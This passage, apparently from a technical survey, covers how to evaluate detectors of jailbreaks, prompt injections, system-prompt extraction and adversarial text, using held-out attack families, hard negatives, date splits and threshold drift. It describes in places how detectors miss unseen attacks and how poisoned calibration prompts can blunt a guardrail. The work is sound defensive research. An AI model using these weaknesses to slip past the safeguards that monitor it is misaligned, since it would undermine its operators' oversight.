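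Averaged over all datasets and victims, their baseline had a balanced accuracy of 91.7% for detecting attacks and 66.7% for naming them. These scores show that a detector can recognise known attack methods in new texts, but they don't measure its recall on a thirteenth method. The attack labeller could not name a new method correctly because it has to choose from a fixed list. This design suited the researchers' purpose, as they expected many attackers to use public tools rather than write their own.

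An evaluator could turn TCAB into a held-out test, since each record includes the original text and the name of the attack, but would have to group the attacks carefully. Asthana and colleagues list Pruthi as a word-level attack, like the synonym-swapping methods, but in the samples it produces misspellings such as "amateirish". An evaluator who used their categories to hold out character edits would leave Pruthi's misspellings in the training data.

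The abuse data also offer a shortcut. The researchers attacked only toxic comments, because few attackers would want to make a harmless comment look toxic, but they drew the unaltered texts at random from toxic and non-toxic comments alike. In the Wikipedia dataset, only 9.6% of comments are toxic. Imagine a rule that ignores alterations and flags every comment that a human reader would call toxic. Human raters still judged 81.2% of the altered Wikipedia comments to be toxic, so the rule would catch about 81% of attacks and flag about 10% of unaltered texts. Its balanced accuracy would be about 86%, compared with 92.8% for the best real detector on attacks against RoBERTa. (This assumes that the unaltered sample has the same share of toxic comments as the whole dataset.)

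The shortcut can't explain the best detector's score of 93.3% on the Hatebase dataset, where 83.2% of comments are toxic and the same rule would do no better than guessing. But we can't tell from the Wikipedia score how much the detector learned about alterations. A fairer test would draw the attacks and the unaltered texts from the same pool of toxic comments.

### Checking that altered texts keep their label

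For the human check, five people rated each text, and Asthana and colleagues used the median rating to decide whether it had kept its original label. About 81% of attacks on the abuse datasets kept their label, compared with only 48% to 52% on the sentiment datasets.

A text that fails this check corrupts the test because it may not be a disguised version of the original. If an attack changes "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", the victim classifier is right to label the new sentence positive. A detector that doesn't flag the sentence is arguably correct, but the test counts this as a missed attack. Training on such sentences teaches the detector to flag ordinary praise.

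The error can be large. If R is the reported recall and v is the share of attacks that kept their label, the recall on those valid attacks lies between (R − (1 − v))/v and R/v, within the limits of 0 and 1. When v is 0.5, a reported recall of 0.90 means the true recall is between 0.80 and 1, but with a reported recall of 0.50 it could be anything from 0 to 1. Held-out families often have low recall, so this check matters most for them.

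Attacks also differ in how often the altered texts keep their label. On one set of film reviews, 31% of texts altered by the BAE attack kept their label, compared with 67% for one version of TextBugger (about 90 texts per attack). If an evaluator held out each attack in turn, differences in label quality could explain part of the difference in recall.

Evaluators should therefore have people rate a sample from every family, remove the texts that fail, and report recall on the rest. The raters should also see some unaltered texts, without knowing which they are, because people will disagree with some of the original labels too.

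### Benign texts altered in the same way

If every misspelled comment in a test is an attack, a detector that flags all misspellings will have perfect recall on those attacks and no false positives. On a real website, it would also flag harmless comments that contain typing errors.

Evaluators can expose this by putting benign texts through the same transformations as the attacks. The invented site's developers could run 1,000 friendly comments through the program that made the character edits. If the detector flagged 600 of them (an invented figure), its recall of 0.98 on character edits would mainly show that it can find misspellings. A false-positive rate close to the 1% it had on unaltered comments would suggest that it had learned something more specific than misspellings.

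Altered benign texts should be split in the same way as the attacks. If paraphrases are the held-out family, paraphrased benign texts should also stay out of training and validation. Otherwise the detector can learn from them what paraphrases look like and that they are harmless.

Whether an altered text is benign depends on the detector's purpose. If a company wants to block every encoded message, even an encoded request for a cake recipe counts as an attack, and the evaluator should say so.

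### Hard negatives

Jailbreaks and injected instructions often contain words, such as "ignore", that also occur in ordinary requests. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary benign text may appear strong while blocking realistic prompts. Tests therefore also need hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble attacks.

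*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a widely used set of 339 harmless sentences that contain trigger words. These words were much more frequent in a collection of known injections than in a collection of normal prompts. After words that didn't belong were filtered out, a language model wrote sentences containing the remaining ones. The set is divided equally into sentences with one, two and three trigger words.

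*PIGuard* (Li et al., 2025) tested leading detectors on these sentences, and accuracy fell to about 60%. Every sentence is benign, so the detectors flagged about 40% of them. *CAPTURE* (2025), a separate benchmark, also found excessive false positives in benign scenarios.

Newer models do much better. Granite, the worst affected model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. ShieldGemma and the study's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 sentences, though that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%. A NotInject score also means little without the same model's recall at the same threshold.

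Hard negatives can leak as well. Goehausen and Sousa report that Gate let through 97.3% of NotInject, but NotInject was one of the 16 datasets in their cross-validation, so each time Gate scored one of its sentences, it had already trained on most of the others. The result measures how Gate handles a familiar kind of hard negative, and isn't directly comparable with the result of a detector that never trained on NotInject.

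A detector that learns to pass one kind of hard negative may still flag another. Li and colleagues designed PIGuard to reduce its bias against trigger words, yet in Liu's test it flagged the message "Password updated.", which isn't an instruction. Developers who train on hard negatives should keep some kinds only for testing, as they do with attack families.

### How the choice of benign texts changes the result

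In May 2026, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compared detectors on three test sets, each half attacks and half benign texts. One combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Another combines prompt injections with all of NotInject. The largest, Qualifire, has 3,986 texts, including injections and benign prompts that weren't designed to look like attacks.

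The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign texts. The word-frequency detector scores a prompt by its words and word pairs. The version with attack cues also checks for suspicious phrases, such as requests to disregard rules.

| Detector | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Word frequency with attack cues | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
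| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The simplest of these four detectors came last on the HarmBench set and first on the other two. LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that the researchers did not retrain, had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on Qualifire and 0.45 on the NotInject set. With false positives capped at 5%, it caught 33% of the attacks in Qualifire but about one of the 339 in the NotInject set.

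NotInject may not be the only cause of that collapse, because the attacks changed along with the benign texts. LLM Guard may also have been worse at detecting those particular injections.

The attack cues are better evidence because adding them changes the detector but not the test set. They raised macro-F1 slightly when the benign texts were ordinary instructions. On the NotInject set, they lowered it from 0.81 to 0.62, and recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 54% to 5%. This would happen if the cues also matched NotInject's harmless sentences and pushed their scores above those of many attacks. But the cues also lowered macro-F1 on Qualifire, so hard negatives are probably not the whole explanation.

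The researchers could have separated the two effects without collecting more data by reporting recall for each collection of attacks and the false-positive rate for each collection of benign texts. At a fixed threshold, recall depends only on the attacks and the false-positive rate depends only on the benign texts, so these results would have shown whether the attacks or the benign texts caused the fall in macro-F1.

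## What tests on unseen families and datasets have found

Detectors tested on attacks missing from their training data have had F1 scores from below 0.5 to almost 1. Detector quality explains only part of that range. Some held-out attacks were closely related to the training attacks, and some tests used benign texts that were much harder to tell from attacks.

### Unseen word swaps

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test of this kind. Its detector looks for words that have a suspiciously large effect on the victim classifier. It hides each word in turn and measures the victim's margin, which is the score of its original label minus the highest score of any other label.

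In one film review, an attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the victim classifier labelled the altered review positive. Hiding "tough" turned the label back to negative, with a margin of −3.64. In the original review, hiding "worst" cut the margin from 6.89 to 3.43 but left the label unchanged. The detector sorts the margins for all the words and passes them to a set of small decision trees.

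The researchers trained the detector on 3,000 reviews from IMDb, a film website. Half were unaltered, and in the other half an attack called PWWS had replaced words with synonyms. They then tested the detector on three other attacks without retraining. Each test set had 500 texts, half of them attacks.

| Attack on IMDb reviews | In the training data? | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Yes | 92.1% | 94.2% |
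| TextFooler | No | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| IGA | No | 88.5% | 95.5% |
| BAE | No | 88.0% | 96.3% |

Recall was higher on all three unseen attacks than on PWWS, so the lower F1 scores for IGA and BAE must come from false positives. Calculated from F1 and recall, the false-positive rate was roughly 10% in the PWWS test and 20% in the IGA and BAE tests. The benign reviews probably differed between tests, because the researchers paired altered reviews with their originals, and different attacks succeed on different reviews.

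All four attacks replace whole words, so this experiment tested transfer within one family. FGWS, a rival detector that relies on how common the words in a text are, did much worse on the same material. Its F1 fell from 89.5% on PWWS to 65.6% on BAE, and it caught only half of the BAE attacks. BAE uses a language model to find replacements that fit the context, which probably makes them less unusual. Treating PWWS and BAE as one family therefore fits the first detector's results but not those of FGWS.

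### Two very different results from 2026

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. A single question may look innocent, so AdvGuard also uses the rest of the session. It links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, so a user who keeps rewording one request creates a large group of linked queries. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high total similarity, and a neural network then classifies these groups by the strength and arrangement of their links, without receiving the queries' text.

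The researchers held out four attack families in turn, removing each from both training and validation. Each round used about 8,000 groups of queries for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them attacks. AdvGuard detected every attack from three families and 99.9% from the fourth, missing about one group. It raised no false alarms. Mean recall was 99.98% and mean F1 was 99.99%.

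The detector in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) had a much lower held-out score. It looks for jailbreaks in which a program has added an optimised passage to the end of a request. At each point in a prompt, the chatbot assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The detector uses the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

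The detector compares each entropy in the user's message with the typical entropy in the system prompt. Subtracting the system prompt's median and dividing by a measure of spread gives a standardised value, Z. The detector then keeps a running total W, updated at each token t:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + Z(t))

It flags the prompt if W reaches a threshold. W soon falls back after a brief spike in uncertainty, but keeps rising while uncertainty stays raised. The method needs no training, only a choice of threshold.

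The test data contained 1,012 benign prompts and 1,012 attacks made by five methods. The researchers chose the benign prompts to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. After matching, classifying prompts by their overall perplexity was no better than guessing.

When the researchers set the threshold using all five attack methods, as in ordinary cross-validation, the entropy detector's F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 across six chatbot models. They then set the threshold without one method and tested on that method alone. At the same settings, the detector's mean F1 was 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47 in three versions of this test. It no longer had an advantage over the best detectors based on perplexity in short stretches of text, which scored 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48.

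Much of the drop in F1 may be due to the smaller share of attacks in the held-out tests. Half the prompts in the ordinary test were attacks, but each held-out test included only one method's attacks, between 100 and 312 prompts. A detector that catches 85% of attacks and flags 22% of benign prompts, roughly what the published results for the chatbot LLaMA-2-7B imply, has an F1 of 0.82 on the balanced test. If every held-out test used all 1,012 benign prompts, the same recall and false-positive rate would give an average F1 of about 0.56 over the five held-out tests. Most of the drop could therefore have happened even if the detector caught unseen attacks as well as familiar ones. Recall for each held-out method would show how much worse it did on unseen attacks.

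The two studies also differ in most other respects:

| | AdvGuard | Entropy-change detector |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector classifies | A group of linked queries | A single prompt |
| What developers fit without the held-out family | A neural network | Only a threshold |
| Benign material | Half of each test; source not named | Matched to attacks on perplexity; outnumbers attacks by 3 to 10 times if every test used all of it |
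| What the attacks have in common | Many similar queries | A sustained rise in uncertainty, faster for some methods than for others |

We therefore can't conclude from the scores that AdvGuard handles new attacks twice as well.

### Explaining a near-perfect score

AdvGuard may detect a general sign of attempts to extract a system prompt, or the four attack families may be closely related. All four produce many variations on a request, although one does so by paraphrasing and another by using a trained AI agent. AdvGuard's network only receives information about how similar the queries are, so the four could amount to one family for this detector.

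The benign queries may also have been easy to recognise. Elsewhere in the study, Nayan and colleagues take them from collections of school maths problems, film reviews and factual questions. Unrelated queries like these would rarely form large groups, so even a crude detector could tell them from an attack.

To distinguish these explanations, evaluators can first add an attack built very differently while keeping the benign texts the same, then add benign texts that share the suspected signal while keeping the original attacks.

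| Explanation | Recall on a very different attack | False positives on harder benign texts |
|---|---|---|
| A general signal | Stays high | Stay low |
| Closely related families | Falls | Stay low |
| Benign texts that are easy to recognise | May stay high | Rise |

More than one explanation can be true at once, which makes both results worse. For AdvGuard, the very different attack might use a series of dissimilar questions to get at the system prompt. The harder benign material might come from someone who asks a chatbot to reword one paragraph twenty times.

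Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on attacks mixed with real conversations, in which people often ask follow-up questions. On WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, AdvGuard caught 98% of attacks and flagged 3.4% of benign queries. Its F1 was lower, at 85.7%, partly because only a tenth of the queries were attacks. With equal numbers of attacks and benign queries, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 97%.

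A simple baseline also helps show how easy a test is. AdvGuard's statistical test for high total similarity still reached 100% recall on three sets of conversations without the neural network, with false-positive rates between 0% and 6.7%. Repetition was evidently a strong signal in this data, though the network reduced false alarms.

The held-out score was also higher than many of the study's main results. When the whole system ran on mixed streams of queries, recall on the same four families ranged from 91% to 100%. Holding out a family should normally make a test harder, so the higher score suggests that complete groups of queries were easier to classify than mixed streams.

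The study's tests on other kinds of attack come closest to the first check. AdvGuard caught 93.7% of jailbreak queries while flagging 10.1% of benign queries, and caught 94.3% of prompt injections while flagging 4.4% of benign queries. These attackers had different goals, and the results don't show whether AdvGuard would catch someone trying to extract a system prompt without repeating similar requests. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGuard may be less sensitive to heavily disguised or varied wording.

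### Holding out a whole dataset

A new dataset can lower a detector's performance more than a new attack does. Mosca and colleagues also tested their IMDb detector on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The attack was still PWWS, but F1 fell from 92.1% to 74.1%. The detector caught 85% of the attacks and, judging from its F1, flagged roughly 40% of the unaltered reviews. The researchers' explanation is that even an unaltered short review may depend on one or two words, which is the pattern the detector looks for. On news articles, F1 was 93.1%, so a change of subject did not lower it in that test.

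In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied the effect of new datasets on a larger scale, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts in total. The 47% that count as attacks include jailbreaks, injected instructions, attempts to extract a password and plain requests for harmful content. The benign texts include office emails and everyday questions to chatbots.

Fomin's main detector applies logistic regression, a simple classifier, to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. The classifier gives each number a weight and combines them into a score. In five-fold cross-validation, texts from every dataset appear in both training and test. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained a new classifier on the others. Fomin merged two datasets for this test because they came from similar password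 games and shared a system prompt, which left 17 datasets.

Fomin compares the two procedures by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every attack scores above every benign text.

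Suppose the invented comment filter scores three attacks at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and four benign comments at 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of an attack and a benign comment, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the test or on a chosen threshold, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the threshold in use is a good one.

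| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two printed AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, which rounding can't explain.)

On Llama, the attack scored lower than the benign text in about 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and 8.8% in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The official test sets that some datasets provide didn't reveal this increase in errors. The AUC on them was 0.997 because their texts came from the same sources as the training data.

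The size of the gap needs some care. Fomin pooled the scores from all held-out datasets before computing AUC, so many pairs compare an attack scored by one classifier with a benign text scored by another. If the classifiers use the scale differently, the pooled AUC can fall even when each one ranks its own dataset well. Accuracy at a fixed threshold for each dataset avoids this mixing. For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compares the accuracy on those sets with the accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

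| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

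The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of its texts, and the deepset test set has only 116 texts, so its small gap is uncertain. The larger gaps would matter in use. Enron contains only benign office emails, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it had trained on none. Mosscap contains only attempts to extract a password, and the detector missed 0.5% of them when it had trained on other Mosscap attempts, but 20.6% when it had not.

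Results also varied between language models. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of injected instructions in tool outputs, the detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks and the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both had near-perfect AUCs in cross-validation, so cross-validation did not reveal the difference.

### How a detector can learn to recognise datasets

Fomin's main suspect is a shortcut. A classifier can learn which dataset a text came from and use that to guess the label. The shortcut would work like this:

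1. Each dataset has its own style. Enron texts look like office emails, for example, and one set of injected instructions always gives a subject followed by a body.
2. Many datasets contain only one class. After the merger, six contain only attacks and five contain only benign texts, so recognising the dataset reveals the label.
3. During training, the classifier gives weight to these signs of style because they help it to predict the labels.
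4. In cross-validation, the test texts come from the same datasets, so the signs still work and raise the score.
5. A held-out dataset has an unfamiliar style, or a style that the classifier associates with the wrong label. Without Enron, for instance, many of the remaining emails contain injected instructions, which could lead the classifier to treat an ordinary email as suspicious.

Based on the published dataset sizes and attack shares, this shortcut could correctly label about 90% of the 105,000 texts without checking them for signs of an attack. A rule would only need to identify each text's dataset perfectly and give the text that dataset's more common label. Scoring each text by its dataset's share of attacks instead would give an AUC of about 0.97, higher than any leave-one-dataset-out result in the table.

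Fomin tested whether the datasets are that easy to recognise by training a classifier to name the source of each text. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. With these features, the classifier named the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% on the original activations and 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets.

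This shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the attack detector uses it. To look for signs of use, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. If w is a feature's weight after training on everything, and w(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, its retention is

r = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 0.2 when one particular dataset is left out but stays above 1.8 when any other is. Its retention is 0.2/2.0, or 0.1, so most of its weight depended on that one dataset. Fomin classes features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) met this definition, and on Gemma 44% did. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

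Eight of the 14 shortcuts were active about equally often in attacks and benign texts. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often in attacks, so they looked useful until Fomin removed a dataset. One kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

But a feature can have low retention without being an artefact. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that genuinely detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed.

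Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the detector to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give more weight to texts from small datasets (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 points |
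| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance attacks and benign texts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies came close to eliminating the gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively and doesn't rule out better settings, particularly for the first, which gave unstable results.

The most informative failed remedy was removing the directions that identify datasets. It raised recall on LLMail, a set of email injections, by 21.4 points but lowered recall on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions hardly changed the overall result. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to detect attacks, so a remedy can't simply delete it.

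Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin also says the result with the 16 directions is consistent with an overlap but does not prove that the two kinds of information are causally entangled.

Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears on mixed datasets. Fomin calculated a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, leaving out a sixth that is 95% attacks. Half of jayavibhav's texts are attacks, so recognising the dataset doesn't help predict the label, yet jayavibhav has the largest gap in the table above. The classifier may have learned signs that separate attacks from benign texts only within jayavibhav. Differing definitions of an attack are another possible cause.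 Some datasets count any harmful request, while others focus on attempts to override instructions. A detector that has learned one definition well will still appear to make errors on a dataset that uses another.

### Holding out a category or a dataset

Fomin also held out whole categories, a coarser version of leave-one-family-out. Removing harmful requests, for example, meant removing both AdvBench and HarmBench, so that neither could help the detector with the other. These are the accuracies on Llama:

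| Category | One dataset held out at a time | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injected instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign texts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Holding out every dataset in a category lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and AUC by 2.8 points compared with leave-one-dataset-out. Almost all of the drop in attack detection was on harmful requests, where the two datasets have similar activations. For jailbreaks and injected instructions, the other datasets in the category had apparently helped the detector little. Recall on LLMail even rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also held out, and Fomin suggests that they had been adding a misleading signal.

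When all five benign-only datasets were left out of training, the detector could learn about benign texts only from the mixed datasets, and its false-positive rate on those five rose from 5.8% to 9.5%.

Detection rates also varied widely between datasets in the same category. With one dataset held out at a time, the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain harmful requests.

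Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates how well a detector will handle texts from a new source when its training data may include similar attacks from other sources. Holding out a category or family estimates how well it will handle a kind of attack missing from its training data. The two tests overlap when only one dataset is devoted to a category. Mosscap, for example, is the only dataset devoted to extracting passwords, so holding it out also removes most of that category.

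Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing will understate the performance loss in real use if several of the datasets were made in the same way. Copied texts can also weaken the test. In an audit, Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them benign, so some held-out benign texts had probably appeared in training.

Holding out attack types has the opposite weakness if every text still comes from familiar datasets. Fomin points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector based on activations, was tested on unseen types of attack but only within the same datasets. Such a test can't show how much the detector relies on the style of those datasets.

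If the developers of the hypothetical comment filter wanted to offer it to another website, they should hold out all the comments from one site. If they expected readers of their own site to start paraphrasing, they should hold out paraphrased comments. If they expected both, they would need to test the filter on paraphrased comments from a site that supplied no training data, along with benign comments from that site.

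## Later attacks and attackers who respond to the detector

Suppose the invented site's developers improve their filter until it catches 90 out of 100 held-out paraphrases. They would like to conclude that it will also catch new attacks next year. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The held-out families resemble the ones that attackers will use later.
- Benign comments stay similar to those in the test.
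- The threshold stays fixed and keeps producing the same recall and false-positive rate.
- Attackers do not change their attacks in response to the detector.

Leave-one-family-out testing checks none of these premises, because every text it uses already existed when the developers built the test. Other studies have tested the premises more directly and found that each can fail.

### Splitting by date

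To find out whether a detector catches later attacks, evaluators can train it on texts from before a certain date and test it on later ones. This method comes from malware research. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) rebuilt two published detectors of malicious Android apps, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and ran them on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malicious. The table shows each detector's F1 score under four ways of splitting the same data.

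| Split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware also comes in families of closely related programs. Cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training data, whereas a detector in real use will encounter families that appeared after its training. Cross-validation also trained the detectors on more apps, which probably explains some of the difference. But both detectors did better on apps older than their training data than on newer apps, so the order of the data seems to matter as well.

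Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. Every training item must be older than every test item, a rule that earlier malware researchers had proposed. The malicious and benign items in each test period must come from the same period. The share of malicious items in the test must match the share in real use.

The second rule prevents a detector from using dates as a shortcut. If the malicious apps are older than the benign ones, a detector can separate them by checking for newer Android functions. Similarly, if the invented site's attacks came from 2024 and its benign comments from 2026, a detector could tell that a comment was benign if it mentioned a 2026 football result.

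A date split also lets evaluators see how quickly a detector gets worse. Pendlebury and colleagues calculate F1 for each month and summarise the results as the area under time, or AUT. For N monthly scores f(1) to f(N),

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × the sum of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2 for k = 1 to N − 1

If the invented filter's F1 were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four months, its AUT would be (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3, or 0.70. The monthly scores are still worth publishing. Over two years, a third malware detector, based on deep learning, had a higher AUT than DREBIN (0.64 against 0.58), but DREBIN did better for the first few months. An operator who retrained every quarter might therefore prefer DREBIN.

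Many collections of attacks have no dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show change over time, however it is split. Even when samples are dated, their labels can include information that was not available at the time. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. An operator training a detector at the end of 2014 would not have had settled verdicts on that year's newest apps.

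### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues applied a date split to jailbreaks. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels. The current detector labels the week's prompts, and the next detector trains on those labels along with the earlier data. Over the whole dataset, this reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3%, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with human labels did no better.

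Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if it already labels most new attacks correctly. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, retraining the detector weekly on its own labels gave a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 98.0% without retraining and 99.8% when they retrained it on human labels.

The slow decline in this dataset partly reflects how the researchers built it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks use 76 exploits from a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten exploits at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and later combined them with different harmful requests. They had no record of how often people used each exploit. An exploit could stay popular for months, so the later test data mix old exploits with new ones, and the 5.5% miss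 rate covers both.

A date split therefore measures overall recall for one particular mix of attacks, which may not last, whereas a held-out family measures recall on that family alone. Overall recall in any period is the average of the families' recalls, weighted by each family's share of the attacks. The original invented filter had a recall of 0.94 on familiar families and 0.20 on paraphrases. If paraphrases made up 5% of next year's attacks, its overall recall would be about 0.90. If they made up half, it would be 0.57.

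Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were missing from the dataset. It caught only 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks that had produced harmful answers, so its success against gradual change did not extend to these attacks.

The second method, active monitoring, did better on both, catching 51% and 79%. It starts when a chatbot gives a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected exploit from the request, and the system tries the same exploit with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak. The method depends less on wording, but it works only after the chatbot has answered. It also missed more jailbreaks than the retrained detector on the main dataset.

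Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to get past it. They suggest that jailbreaks changed because chatbot companies kept training their models to resist the existing ones. Their results therefore describe how attacks changed while attackers were trying to get past the chatbots, not the detector.

### Changes in benign texts

A detector can get worse when the benign prompts change, even if the attacks stay the same. *Beyond AUROC* tests MTK, a detector that compares a chatbot's internal response to a prompt with its responses to known benign and malicious prompts. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the chatbot.

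The threshold was somewhat uncertain because it came from only 200 Dolly prompts, but that uncertainty can't explain a gap this large. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the target. It also showed that the detector missed many attacks from some families.

A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms on new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines guardrails that judge AI agents' replies by their similarity to other texts. When the researchers set the threshold for one rule, it raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also caught only one of 19 real problems, down from 11. The new tasks changed both the wording of the requests and the format of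 the source material, so the study can't show which caused the false alarms.

The developers of the invented filter could check for this without collecting new attacks. Each month, they could have people label a random sample of new comments and count how many benign ones the filter flags.

### A fixed threshold can change its meaning

A threshold's effect can change even if the operator never adjusts it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the detector or threshold.

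In 18 such comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUC doesn't change because the prompts stay in the same order, but more benign prompts score above the old threshold.

To correct this, the operator keeps the benign prompts that set the original threshold, scores them again after each update and chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group of nine comparisons, this brought the false-positive rate back to its target without any new labels. The operator also has to protect the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold rose so far that the detector flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

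A detector that uses only the text of a prompt doesn't depend on the chatbot's activations, but retraining the detector can also change its scores, as the widely varying thresholds in PIDS-Bench showed. Weekly retraining may help a detector keep up with new attacks, but its developers then have to check the threshold every week.

### When a statistical guarantee meets a new source

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee about their error rate, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. One of these methods, conformal prediction, compares a new example with a set of earlier examples, called the calibration data. Its guarantee requires the new and earlier examples to be exchangeable, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains as every ordering of them being equally probable. This means that an example's position in the order gives no information about it.

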